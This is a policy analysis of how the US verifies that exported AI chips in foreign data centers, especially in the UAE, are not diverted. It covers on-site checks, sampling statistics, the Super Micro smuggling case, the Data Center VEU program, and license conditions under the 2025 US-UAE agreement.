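A 2025 law requires BIS to report annually to congressional committees on end-use checks and on certain license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

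### What an officer can establish in a server hall

AI chips are inside servers, which stand in racks, so an officer walking through a data hall sees the racks and perhaps the front panels of the servers, but not the chips. The officer can still learn a good deal from a careful visit.

A visit can most easily confirm that the data center exists and is running. A hall full of running AI servers needs a large electricity supply and powerful cooling, and it has staff who can explain how it works. Checking for these is enough to expose a buyer who invented a data center to get a license.

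An officer can tie servers to a particular sale by comparing their serial numbers with those in the exporter's records. The chips, or the modules that carry them, have their own serial numbers, which the server's management software can usually display. But that software runs on the operator's machines, so an officer who relies on it is partly trusting the company being checked. Opening some of the servers gives better evidence but interrupts the operator's business.

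The officer can check quantity by counting the servers and multiplying by the number of chips in each. The total will rarely match the sales records exactly, even at a site that follows the rules, because operators return failed chips to the supplier. The officer then needs to see repair and return papers for the missing chips. A count of the whole hall may also include servers from other shipments.

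Electricity use provides a rough check on how many servers a site is running. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 1,000 such servers need about 10 megawatts before cooling. If a site claims to run that many at full load but receives only 3 megawatts, the claim is false. Electricity bills can also show when the load changed in the months before the visit. But electricity use cannot reveal a small loss. If 10 of the 1,000 servers disappeared, the load would fall by about 100 kilowatts, which ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide.

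An officer can also examine access controls, including locks, cameras, the list of people who may enter, and the administrator accounts that control the servers. Badge records and system logs are more useful than checking the locks because they cover the period before the visit. The officer still has to judge whether the logs are complete and whether staff follow the written rules when nobody is visiting.

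### How many chips to check

If an officer cannot check every chip, the alternative is to check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the chips on the list is missing and the officer looks for *n* of them. The chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one missing chip, the officer needs that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

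*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The required sample is about 59 chips if 5 percent are missing and about 299 if 1 percent are missing. The table applies the formula to a hall that should contain 100,000 chips.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

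In a large hall, the sample size needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number. This makes sampling attractive for very big sites, where an officer can detect a large diversion by checking a few dozen chips. Small diversions are harder to detect. If an operator removed 100 chips from the hall in the table, a check of 299 would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding any of them missing.

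The formula treats the number of chips as very large. In a smaller hall the officer needs somewhat fewer checks, because each chip found in place raises the chance that the next one checked will be missing. If 10 of 1,000 listed chips are missing, 258 checks are enough.

The calculation also assumes that the officer has a complete list of the chips that should be there, chooses from it at random without the operator's influence, and can find each chosen chip and tell whether it is the right one. It assumes that nobody moves chips during the visit to cover a gap. These conditions depend on access, which the host government and the company control. If the operator can declare part of the hall off limits, the 95 percent figure no longer applies to the whole hall.

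Someone who diverts chips will probably take whole servers. An officer who saves time by checking all eight chips in each of eight servers has checked 64 chips, more than the 59 in the table, but has made only eight independent choices. If 5 percent of the servers are gone, the chance of finding one missing is about 34 percent, not 95 percent. To reach 95 percent, the officer would have to choose 59 different servers.

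Even if all 59 chips are present, the officer has good evidence only that fewer than 5 percent of the total are missing. In a hall of 100,000 chips, several thousand could still be missing.

Time is the practical obstacle. China sometimes allowed officers half a day. If that means four hours, an officer checking 299 chips would have about 48 seconds for each, including the walk between racks. The operator's software could report every serial number in minutes, and the officer could then compare a random sample of that report with the actual machines.

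### Remote customers and the day after the visit

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show who uses them. Data centers rent out computing power, and customers can log in from other countries. Every chip may be in its rack, with the right serial number, while running work for someone to whom BIS would have refused a license. GAO raised the same objection to the supercomputer visits that began in 1998, and the problem is larger now because data centers routinely rent to remote customers.

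Evidence about customers is in contracts, payment records, identity checks and network logs. An officer may ask for these, but the operator keeps them and may have promised its customers confidentiality. A customer can also be a reseller or a new company whose real owner is hard to trace. To investigate such a customer, BIS would need financial investigators and probably help from other governments.

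The purpose of a computation is even harder to establish. Two customers may run very similar calculations to train models, one for customer service and the other for military planning. Even if the operator showed the officer that a chip was training a model, the officer would still not know what the model was for. The purpose matters legally because BIS issued a policy statement in May 2025 on the controls that may apply to chips used to train AI models.

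A visit also shows only what is at the site that day. An operator could sell a rack of servers the week after the officer leaves, and an ordinary end-use check does not guarantee a return visit. BIS might learn of the sale from an informant, a supplier's maintenance records or a later visit. Seals, cameras or regular reports could cover the time between visits, as might location checks built into the chips. Each would need the operator's continuing cooperation, and someone at BIS would have to review the results.

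### The Super Micro case

A March 2026 criminal case tested visits by both a supplier and officials. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. Liaw was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which co-led the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

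According to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), prosecutors allege that the three men sold servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips to an unnamed Southeast Asian company and arranged for them to go on to Chinese customers. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors also allege decoys fooled the auditors in both a supplier's audit and a later one by the Commerce Department. These allegations come from an indictment and have not been proven in court.

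If prosecutors prove their allegations, the case will be strong evidence against relying on visits that only confirm that equipment is present. The Commerce Department did check, so a shortage of officers does not explain the failure, and hiring more officers to make the same kind of visit would do little to prevent another.

The case also raises doubts about leaving the checks to suppliers. A supplier knows its products and may have service records that no official has, but it also earns money from the sale. In this case, prosecutors accuse one of Super Micro's directors and allege that the defendants hid the scheme from the company's compliance staff as well as from the government. A supplier's audit is more reliable if the auditors do not report to the people who made the sale.

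Kessler cited the indictment to Congress as one of his agency's landmark cases, along with penalties against Applied Materials, Cadence Design Systems and Bosch over chipmaking equipment, design software and other goods. He credited BIS's agents and enforcement unit and did not mention an end-use check in any of the four cases. Checks may have supplied leads that he had no reason to discuss, but his examples do not show that visits uncover large diversions.

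The alleged route ran through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. A company that passes servers on needs to show equipment only on the day of a visit, but a working data center in Abu Dhabi needs thousands of working chips every day to serve its paying customers. An officer there can ask to see the servers run and compare the result with months of electricity bills and customer records.

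## The Data Center Validated End-User program, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered foreign data centers a way to receive AI chips without a separate license for each transaction. To get this Data Center Validated End-User (Data Center VEU) authorization, an operator had to show its security plans and customer list to four US departments. After approval, it had to report every six months on its chips and their use, and BIS could require it to accept inspections. If applied, these requirements would have given officials much of the information they lack on an ordinary visit. But BIS replaced the program after 103 days, declined to enforce the replacement, and removed the authorization in November 2026. It is unclear whether any data center received the authorization.

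### Applying for the authorization

BIS reasoned that some countries subject to the chip controls had data centers secure enough to hold the chips. It could vet the operator of such a data center once instead of examining every sale. The terms are in section 748.15 of the export rules, which BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

The data center had to be in a country for which BIS required a license for advanced AI chips, but not one under a US arms embargo, such as China. The UAE met both conditions. The operator could apply for itself, or a prospective seller could apply on its behalf. Applicants had to submit a request for an advisory opinion that listed the goods sellers intended to ship.

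An approved operator could receive chips and any other goods on the Commerce Control List that required a license for its country and that its data center needed. The exceptions were military goods in the "600 series" and goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The operator could use the goods only in its own facilities at authorized locations. It could move them between those locations within the country, but it could not pass them to another company, and it needed separate permission to send them to another country.

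A refusal carried no formal penalty, since the data center could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

BIS expected ten applications, few enough that it could have examined each data center closely. It counted them under an existing paperwork estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission. That is implausibly short for applications that had to cover cybersecurity, staffing and network design, but the estimate was for license paperwork in general, so it is less informative than the expected number of applications.

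### What the operator had to disclose

The operator had to name its current and potential customers, unless a law forbade it or the circumstances were similarly exceptional. An ordinary promise of confidentiality to a customer would probably not have been enough reason to withhold a name. The operator also had to describe its business dealings and corporate ties with anyone on the main US blacklists, including BIS's Entity List, its list of military end users, and the sanctions lists of the Treasury and State departments.

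For each site, the operator had to describe its physical security, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and its "logical" security, meaning the controls on who can log in to the machines. It also had to provide:

- a cybersecurity plan that followed the relevant standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology
- plans for logging activity, vetting staff, and investigating and reporting incidents
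- an explanation of its network and the companies that provided services for it
- a plan to keep prohibited technology and suppliers out of its supply chain
- an overview of its export-control training and compliance procedures.

A cloud provider also had to explain how it identified its customers and gave them access to computing power. A technology control plan had to state how much computing power each intended use required, which could have given officials a baseline for checking later reports. For example, if an operator had said that a customer needed 500 chips for a translation service and later reports showed the customer using 5,000, officials could have asked about the difference.

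An officer visiting a server hall would have found these documents very useful. The network plan would have shown which outside sites could reach the machines, and the tenant procedures where to look for evidence of a customer's identity. But the operator wrote all of these documents, and an officer on site could test their claims about locks far more easily than their claims about who owned a customer.

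BIS required the operator to keep its application accurate by promptly reporting any material change, both while BIS was considering the request and after approval. For example, if a company on the Entity List had bought one of the data center's customers, the operator would presumably have had to tell BIS at once rather than wait for its next regular report.

### Four departments and a foreign government

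The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, decided whether to approve applications. It considered the operator's compliance with US export controls, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its plans for its technology. It also considered whether officials should visit the site before approval. Such a visit would have amounted to a pre-license check for a whole data center.

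The committee had to judge whether the operator could prevent both diversion and misuse of its computing resources. GAO had found that the supercomputer visits of the late 1990s could detect diversion but could not verify use. Misuse was harder to assess than diversion, and BIS needed the customer information even to attempt an assessment.

The committee also looked at the host country's own export controls and its support for the multilateral groups that coordinate such controls. For the UAE, one concern would have been its limited controls on goods in transit.

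In the rule's preamble, BIS also wrote that the departments would consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about "the safe and secure use" of the technology. An interested company's "national government" would have to approach the Commerce and State departments to give them. For an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi, the host country and the national government are both the UAE, but for an American cloud company there, "national government" seems to mean the US government. The sensible reading is that the UAE would still have given the assurances, because only the UAE can police its own territory.

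Section 748.15 does not mention the assurance, and BIS did not prescribe a form for it. A promise about safe use does not include a promise to admit inspectors, so the UAE could have promised to protect the chips and still insisted on approving every visit. The two governments could have settled access in the same talks, but BIS did not require them to.

### What the approval letter could add

Once the committee had approved an application, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions. BIS planned to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case. Its examples included security requirements, a bar on people who worked for countries of concern or for anyone on the Entity List, a requirement to accept inspections, and limits on the computing power the data center supplied to entities or countries of concern.

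These were only examples, so the requirement to admit inspectors could have varied from one data center to another. The table separates the terms that section 748.15 set for every data center from those that depended on each data center's own letter.

| Subject | Fixed for every data center | Dependent on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Only goods the data center needed, with some exclusions | The particular items |
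| Security | No specific standard | Physical measures and access controls |
| Customers | A list every six months | Who to exclude and how much computing power to allow |
| Records | BIS could review them, including on site | More detailed records |
| Machines | Willingness to accept on-site reviews was a factor in approval | Whether officials could inspect and what they could examine |

BIS did not put a number on the "prohibited thresholds" for computing power, so each letter would have needed one, along with a way to measure it. Suppose one customer rents 1,000 chips for 180 days and another rents 10,000 chips for 18 days. Both use 180,000 chip-days, so a limit on total use would treat them alike. A limit on chips used at once would catch the second customer much sooner, and that customer is running a large cluster, which matters for training an advanced model. If the operator reported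 only half-year averages, officials might never learn that the cluster had existed.

### The half-yearly reports

A data center had to report by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second. Section 748.15 required four kinds of information, each "as appropriate":

1. The current inventory of goods the data center had received under the authorization.
2. When the goods arrived and who received them.
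3. How the data center was using its computing power.
4. Its current customers and how they were using the machines.

Suppliers also had to keep or file records. A company that sent goods to the data center from a third country had to report their quantity, value and classification every six months. Companies shipping from the United States did not have to file that report, but every supplier had to obtain an end-use certificate from the data center before its first shipment and notify the data center in writing of what it was sending. BIS could therefore compare a supplier's records with the data center's and ask about any discrepancy, for example if the supplier had recorded 2,000 chips and the data center 1,800.

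This comparison works well for deliveries but less well for what happens afterward. Suppose a data center reports 10,000 chips at the end of December, receives 2,000 more by the end of June, and returns 50 failed chips to the supplier. It should then have 11,950. But the required information did not include removals, so an official who saw that 50 chips were missing could not have told from the report whether they had failed or been sold. A letter could have fixed this by requiring repair and disposal records with serial numbers, which section 748.15 did not mention.

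An operator could also have hidden the loss by reporting 12,000 chips. The deliveries would still have matched the suppliers' records, and only counting the machines could have shown that the report was false.

The inventory also fell short of a treaty declaration because it covered only goods that the data center had received under the authorization. It would not have listed any chips in the same hall that had arrived earlier under individual licenses or come from a Chinese supplier.

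The reports could also be slow to reveal a problem. If someone removed a rack of servers on January 1, the first report covering that date would not be due until July 15, 195 days later. The duty to report material changes promptly would have helped if an honest operator had noticed the loss, but it would have been little use if the operator had sold the rack.

### Records and machines

BIS had a clear right to see a data center's records. Its officials would periodically review the end-use certificates and the information in the half-yearly reports, though section 748.15 did not set an interval. The data center had to allow these reviews on site if BIS asked.

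Such a review would have allowed an official to read the data center's inventory records on site. It is less clear whether the official could have entered the server hall to count the chips. BIS might have argued that reviewing information about an inventory requires seeing the inventory itself, and the operator could have answered that the paragraph covered only records. An explicit inspection condition in the approval letter would have avoided that dispute.

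BIS's example of such a condition was fairly broad. It allowed US government officials to carry out inspections or on-site reviews "as necessary" to determine whether the data center was meeting its conditions. If those conditions included security measures and limits on customers, the officials would have had grounds to examine door locks, user accounts and evidence of computing use. BIS also did not restrict the work to its own export control officers, so it could have brought in engineers from the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, for work that a law-enforcement agent might find difficult.

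But the example did not specify how much notice officials would give, how often they could visit, or whether they could open servers and copy logs. An operator could have interpreted "as necessary" much more narrowly than BIS did.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of an authorization. As with an ordinary end-use check, the main threat was the loss of future deliveries, and officials would have needed the Emirati government's permission to enter a data center.

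### When the conditions ended

Under paragraph (h) of section 748.15, the conditions attached to a type of chip at a data center ended if BIS lifted the license requirement for that chip or let sellers ship it to that location under a license exception. BIS did not have to decide that the data center had earned this. The conditions ended for chips already in the building as well as for new ones.

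Suppose BIS had approved a data center in Abu Dhabi on condition that it limit the computing power it supplied to certain foreign customers. If BIS had later removed the license requirement for the chips, that limit would have ended. The operator would still have had to follow the general export rules if it resold the chips, and would have remained liable for earlier violations. If the chips had become eligible for a license exception instead, the terms of that exception would have applied.

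Such a rule makes good commercial sense. Without it, a company that had volunteered for close scrutiny could have stayed under stricter limits than a competitor that later bought the same chips without a license. The drawback is that a change in licensing policy could have left officials without the means to check how a data center was using its chips, even if their concerns about it had not changed.

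It is less clear whether a duty to admit inspectors would have ended. Paragraph (h) ended conditions "associated with the items", which clearly covers a limit on the use of particular chips. But a general promise to accept visits might have concerned the data center as a whole rather than particular chips. The answer would probably have depended on the wording of the approval letter.

Paragraph (i) kept records of goods shipped before the change open to review, including on site. An official could therefore still have confirmed, for example, that 5,000 chips had arrived in March. But unless an inspection condition survived the change, the official might have had no right to check whether the chips were still there.

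This became a practical problem in July 2026, when BIS allowed approved recipients in the UAE to receive AI chips without a license. If one of them had held a Data Center VEU on the 2024 terms, paragraph (h) would have ended the conditions on those chips, and only the new arrangement could have imposed any continuing duties.

### The older program in China and India

BIS built the data-center program on an older one for trusted companies in China and India, which it renamed the General VEU. By October 2007, participants in China included Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Boeing Tianjin Composites.

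| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Countries subject to the chip license requirement, except those under a US arms embargo |
| Transfers within the country | Permitted under the program's terms | Only between the operator's own authorized sites |
| Regular reports from the recipient | Not required by section 748.15 | Every six months |
| Reports from suppliers in third countries | Every year | Every six months |

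The older approvals could include limits that an engineer can check by testing the equipment. Boeing Tianjin, for example, could receive certain machine tools only if their accuracy was no better than 13 microns. The possible limits on a data center's customers would have been much harder to check, because the same chip can serve a permitted customer and a prohibited one on the same day.

In 2008, GAO questioned whether the Commerce Department had secured the on-site reviews that the older program relied on in China. A company there could agree to admit American officials, but that did not bind the Chinese government. Even under the two countries' 2004 understanding on end-use visits, China's commerce ministry could limit what American officials saw.

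The host-government assurance of 2024 partly addressed this problem by bringing that government into talks before the chips arrived, when the United States had the most influence. If Washington had used those talks to obtain permission for inspections, the program would have been stronger than its predecessor. An assurance that covered only the use and protection of the technology would not have resolved GAO's objection.

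The older program also shows how easily BIS can withdraw trusted status. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) removed Intel's former chipmaking business in Dalian and the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the program. BIS published the decision on September 2, 2025, and the removals took effect 120 days later, on December 31. Section 748.15 allowed BIS to revoke an authorization without first finding a violation. A data center that accepted inspections in exchange for a steady supply of chips would therefore have had no guarantee of keeping that supply, even if it passed every inspection.

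### Two replacements that BIS never enforced

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS replaced the Data Center VEU with two new authorizations. These were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers.

Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply to become universal validated end users. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a single universal authorization would have let such a company build data centers around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries. Other companies could apply for a national authorization, which would have covered data centers in specified locations. An Emirati operator would have needed a national authorization, because the UAE was not among the 18 most favored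 countries. An American cloud company could have used a universal authorization for a data center in the same city as the Emirati operator's.

Under the two authorizations, BIS capped the chips available to national participants in each country and restricted where universal participants could place their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

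To check these limits, BIS would have needed reliable chip totals from every participating site in a country and, for a universal participant, from the company's data centers elsewhere. An official who counts every chip in one building in Abu Dhabi can tell whether that building matches its records, but not whether the UAE as a whole is below its cap. A missing or double-counted site could have made the total wrong even if officials had counted perfectly in each building they visited.

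The January rule also set baseline security duties for participants. Under the 2024 program, an operator proposed its own security plan and BIS could add requirements in a letter. A common baseline would have helped officials compare sites and know in advance what to look for. Most of the rule required compliance from May 15, 2025, but the baseline duties applied from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

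The Trump administration abandoned the rule before either date. Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it, and the agency announced that it would formally rescind it. The announcement came in the week of the May deadline, while President Trump was visiting the Middle East, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told senators that it sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI.

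Smith complained about access to chips, which had little to do with whether officials should inspect the data centers that received them. The administration could in principle have dropped the country limits and kept the security and reporting requirements, but it set the whole rule aside and promised a replacement. The older license requirements for most of the Middle East stayed in force, so BIS could still attach conditions to individual licenses.

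The decision could reassure companies worried about being punished for breaking the January rule, but it was much less useful to those that wanted a permission the rule created. The rule had replaced the 2024 authorization in the regulations, and BIS had disowned the rule without formally repealing it. An operator in Abu Dhabi that wanted trusted status in the summer of 2025 would have had good reason to ask BIS which terms applied, or to seek an ordinary license instead.

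### The removal in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after promising to do so. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the government "never" enforced the Diffusion Rule. The new rule amended part 748, which contains the validated end-user program, but its summary does not mention the program.

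According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the Data Center VEU, two license exceptions and the controls on AI model weights. The firm does not distinguish the 2024 authorization from the universal and national versions that replaced it. The distinction matters because repealing the replacements could, in theory, have restored the original.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule, kept one of its license exceptions, and restored the earlier license requirements for the country groups that include the UAE. BIS therefore did not fully return to the rules in force before January 2025, and the word "rescinds" does not establish what happened to each provision. Because Holland & Knight refers to the Data Center VEU by name and without qualification,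 the most natural reading is that BIS removed the authorization in all its versions.

Paragraph (i) kept records open to review after BIS lifted a license requirement, but it did not cover the repeal of the program itself. After the repeal, BIS could still have used its general record-keeping rules to demand records from a former participant. A right to inspect machines would have been harder to defend if it had existed only as a condition of the authorization.

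### Whether any data center took part

An approval would have been public, because only companies named in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 could receive goods under a validated end-user authorization. The 2024 rule added a column to that list showing which type of authorization each company held. The entries published with the rule for AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing Tianjin, CSMC and Intel Dalian were all for the General VEU. They are not evidence about demand from data centers, because BIS published them on the day the new program began.

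It is unclear whether BIS added a data center later. The expectation of ten applications does not show that BIS received ten or approved any. Under the original terms, an applicant would have had only 103 days to assemble its security plans and customer list, persuade its government to approach Washington, and pass a review by four departments. Even a data center approved before the end of 2024 would have owed its first half-yearly report on January 15, 2025, two days after the replacement rule took effect.

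It is just as unclear whether officials reviewed a data center under the program, and this would be harder to find out. A company's name in Supplement No. 7 would show that BIS had approved it, but not that anyone had visited. The Export Control Reform Act would normally keep the approval letter, the half-yearly reports and the results of any review confidential. Congressional committees can ask the Commerce Department for such information, including how many data centers applied, what their letters required, and whether an official ever compared an inventory with the machines.

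## The 2025 US–UAE agreement and the chip licenses issued under it

Individual export licenses allowed Gulf data centers to receive AI chips while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left its rules for trusted data centers unenforced. From May 2025, a political agreement between the United States and the UAE supported the Emirati licenses. The licenses carry security and reporting conditions, which are the most likely basis for a US right to inspect the data centers. The Commerce Department has announced these conditions only in general terms.

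Licenses might have been a stopgap, since BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration sent a draft replacement for interagency review early in 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm that works on chip security in the Gulf. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule.

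### What the two governments published

The two governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same four-paragraph statement under the title *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

In the statement, the governments agree to cooperate on critical technologies and protect them under "a set of joint commitments", which they do not list. The United States will help the UAE launch a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, "while meeting robust US security standards". The governments will also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The statement does not mention diversion, audits or visits by US officials.

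The statement provides for a working group, to be set up within 30 days, that would "implement, monitor and assess progress". The group was to monitor the partnership, and the statement does not give it access to any data center. It held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, more than ten months after the announcement, according to a State Department account in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

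The four-paragraph statement is probably not the whole agreement. On the day of the announcement, the White House described a signed agreement with promises that the statement leaves out. The signed text could therefore contain terms on inspection, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot rely on them.

### What officials and reporters added

Most public information about security under the agreement comes from two official descriptions, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) and the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The table compares them with the published statement.

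| Subject | Published statement | White House and Commerce descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | No mention | The UAE promises "strong protections" and will bring its national security regulations closer to US ones |
| Who may use the computing power | No mention | US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, with tighter identity checks on customers |
| Who runs the data centers | No mention | American companies, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
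| Matching investment | General cooperation on Emirati investment | The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own |
| Number of chips | No mention | No mention |
| Audits or visits by US officials | No mention | No mention |

Lutnick's point about American operators could matter a great deal for inspection, because BIS can subpoena records from an American company and fine it at home without asking an Emirati ministry. But according to the same Commerce release, G42, a state-linked AI company in Abu Dhabi, would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with" several US companies. If G42 shares control of the machines, American officials may need its cooperation as well.

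The chip figures came from press reports of what the governments were considering. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cited unnamed sources who said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) referred to reports of a deal for more than a million. The US issued no license for such a quantity in 2025.

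On May 13, two days before the announcement, BIS told exporters that data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of equipment containing advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny", according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is planned to be 100 times that size. BIS also kept the license requirement for most Gulf states, so the agreement alone did not entitle anyone in the UAE to chips.

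The chips were slow to follow the agreement. In July, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, told The National (2025) that teams from both countries were still working "to get chips moving".

### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft was already receiving chips in the UAE before the agreement. Microsoft (2025) reported that licenses from the Biden administration had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, in a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s. The company attributed the licenses partly to its work to meet their "cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions".

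In September 2025, Commerce approved licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft said it was the first company to obtain licenses for the UAE under the Trump administration that year, and that the September licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". It did not describe the safeguards or mention inspections.

The new chips were GB300s, from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation. When Microsoft announced the licenses on November 3, the Associated Press (2025) reported that the company could ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips. That overstates the number of chips, because the figure is in A100 equivalents and one GB300 has the computing power of several A100s. Microsoft did not publish its conversion rate, but if one GB300 counted as ten A100s, the 60,400 A100 equivalents would be 6,040 GB300s.

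A limit in A100 equivalents is a limit on computing power. An officer checking the shipment would need to know how many A100s each chip model counts as. The officer cannot tell from a count of servers whether the operator has kept to the limit unless the license also sets that rate.

Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42, also has a private agreement with the company. The two signed it in April 2024 and called it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it, but no government is a party to it. It commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer identity checks, among other subjects.

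Microsoft's agreement with G42 could give it considerable insight into G42's operations. Silicon UK reported that G42 had worked with the Chinese company Huawei and agreed to use American technology instead. An American partner that could check this change would be useful to the US government. Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards". But a contract between two companies does not entitle a BIS officer to enter a building, and Microsoft has a financial interest in G42's success.

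### 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain

G42 received its own authorization on November 19, 2025, together with Humain, a government-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that "both companies" could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) and *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* (Hawkins) both reported the limit as 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total.

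| Recipient | Date | Quantity | Conditions stated in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE | Before January 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| Microsoft, UAE | September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | "Updated and stringent" safeguards |
| G42, UAE | November 19, 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
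| Humain, Saudi Arabia | November 19, 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |

At the same illustrative rate of ten A100s to one GB300, G42's ceiling is almost six times what Microsoft obtained in September. It is still small beside the ambitions of both governments, at 7 percent of the 500,000 chips a year that Reuters' sources had mentioned. If each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, drew 2 kilowatts, 35,000 of them would need 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Humain said on the day of the approval that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Business Recorder. It would need many more approvals to do so, which gave Washington some influence over it.

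Commerce made the approvals conditional on the security and reporting requirements, but it said BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that BIS had not settled every detail by the day of the announcement. Commerce promised to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis" but did not say whether its officers would visit the sites or only read the companies' reports.

### How a license condition becomes an inspection right

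If a license requires a company to admit inspectors, BIS can treat a refusal as a violation of the export rules rather than only a reason for suspicion. This is the main advantage of such a requirement over an ordinary end-use check.

The value of the condition depends on whom it binds. The exporter is responsible for obtaining the license and recipients for preventing diversion, according to an advisory for data-center operators on Mondaq (2026). BIS can also impose conditions on the data center's operator. When Microsoft ships chips to its own data centers, one American company is both exporter and operator, so BIS knows whom to hold responsible. G42 would normally buy from a chip or server supplier, and a condition that bound only the supplier would be nearly useless for inspection, because the supplier cannot give inspectors access to G42's data centers.

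The operator also has to know its duties. In the early 2000s, GAO found that most of the foreign companies it approached had no copy of their license conditions. A company negotiating directly with BIS over 35,000 chips should not have that problem, but a subcontractor running part of its site might.

The best public example of what these conditions require comes from Saudi Arabia, where King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs a supercomputer, Shaheen III, with a section of licensed AI chips. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the university's export license required controls on AI models, screening of end uses and rules for handling data. The university adapted a committee that had reviewed research computing since 2009 so that it could also assess projects against the license.

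Commerce also approved Alvarez & Marsal as the "third-party security consultant" for the KAUST site. The firm discloses this interest in its paper and argues for giving such consultants a permanent role. It recommends that the consultants verify compliance continuously and that operators keep inventories by serial number, authorize users project by project, and report problems to a higher level.

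A consultant who works with a site for months can learn how it approves users in practice, which an officer on a short visit cannot. But a consultant has no power to punish anyone, and one paid by the operator has a reason not to upset it. Alvarez & Marsal lists conflicts of interest among the questions the government still has to resolve. The government could reduce the problem by choosing the consultant itself, or by sending its own engineers to repeat some of the work.

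Commerce's statement about G42 and Humain mentions neither consultants nor visits. A useful condition on visits would have to name who may enter. It would also have to settle details that BIS left open in its 2024 example for the Data Center VEU, such as the notice period and access to the machines. Without such details, an operator could offer a tour of the building and claim to have complied.

#### What a breach would cost

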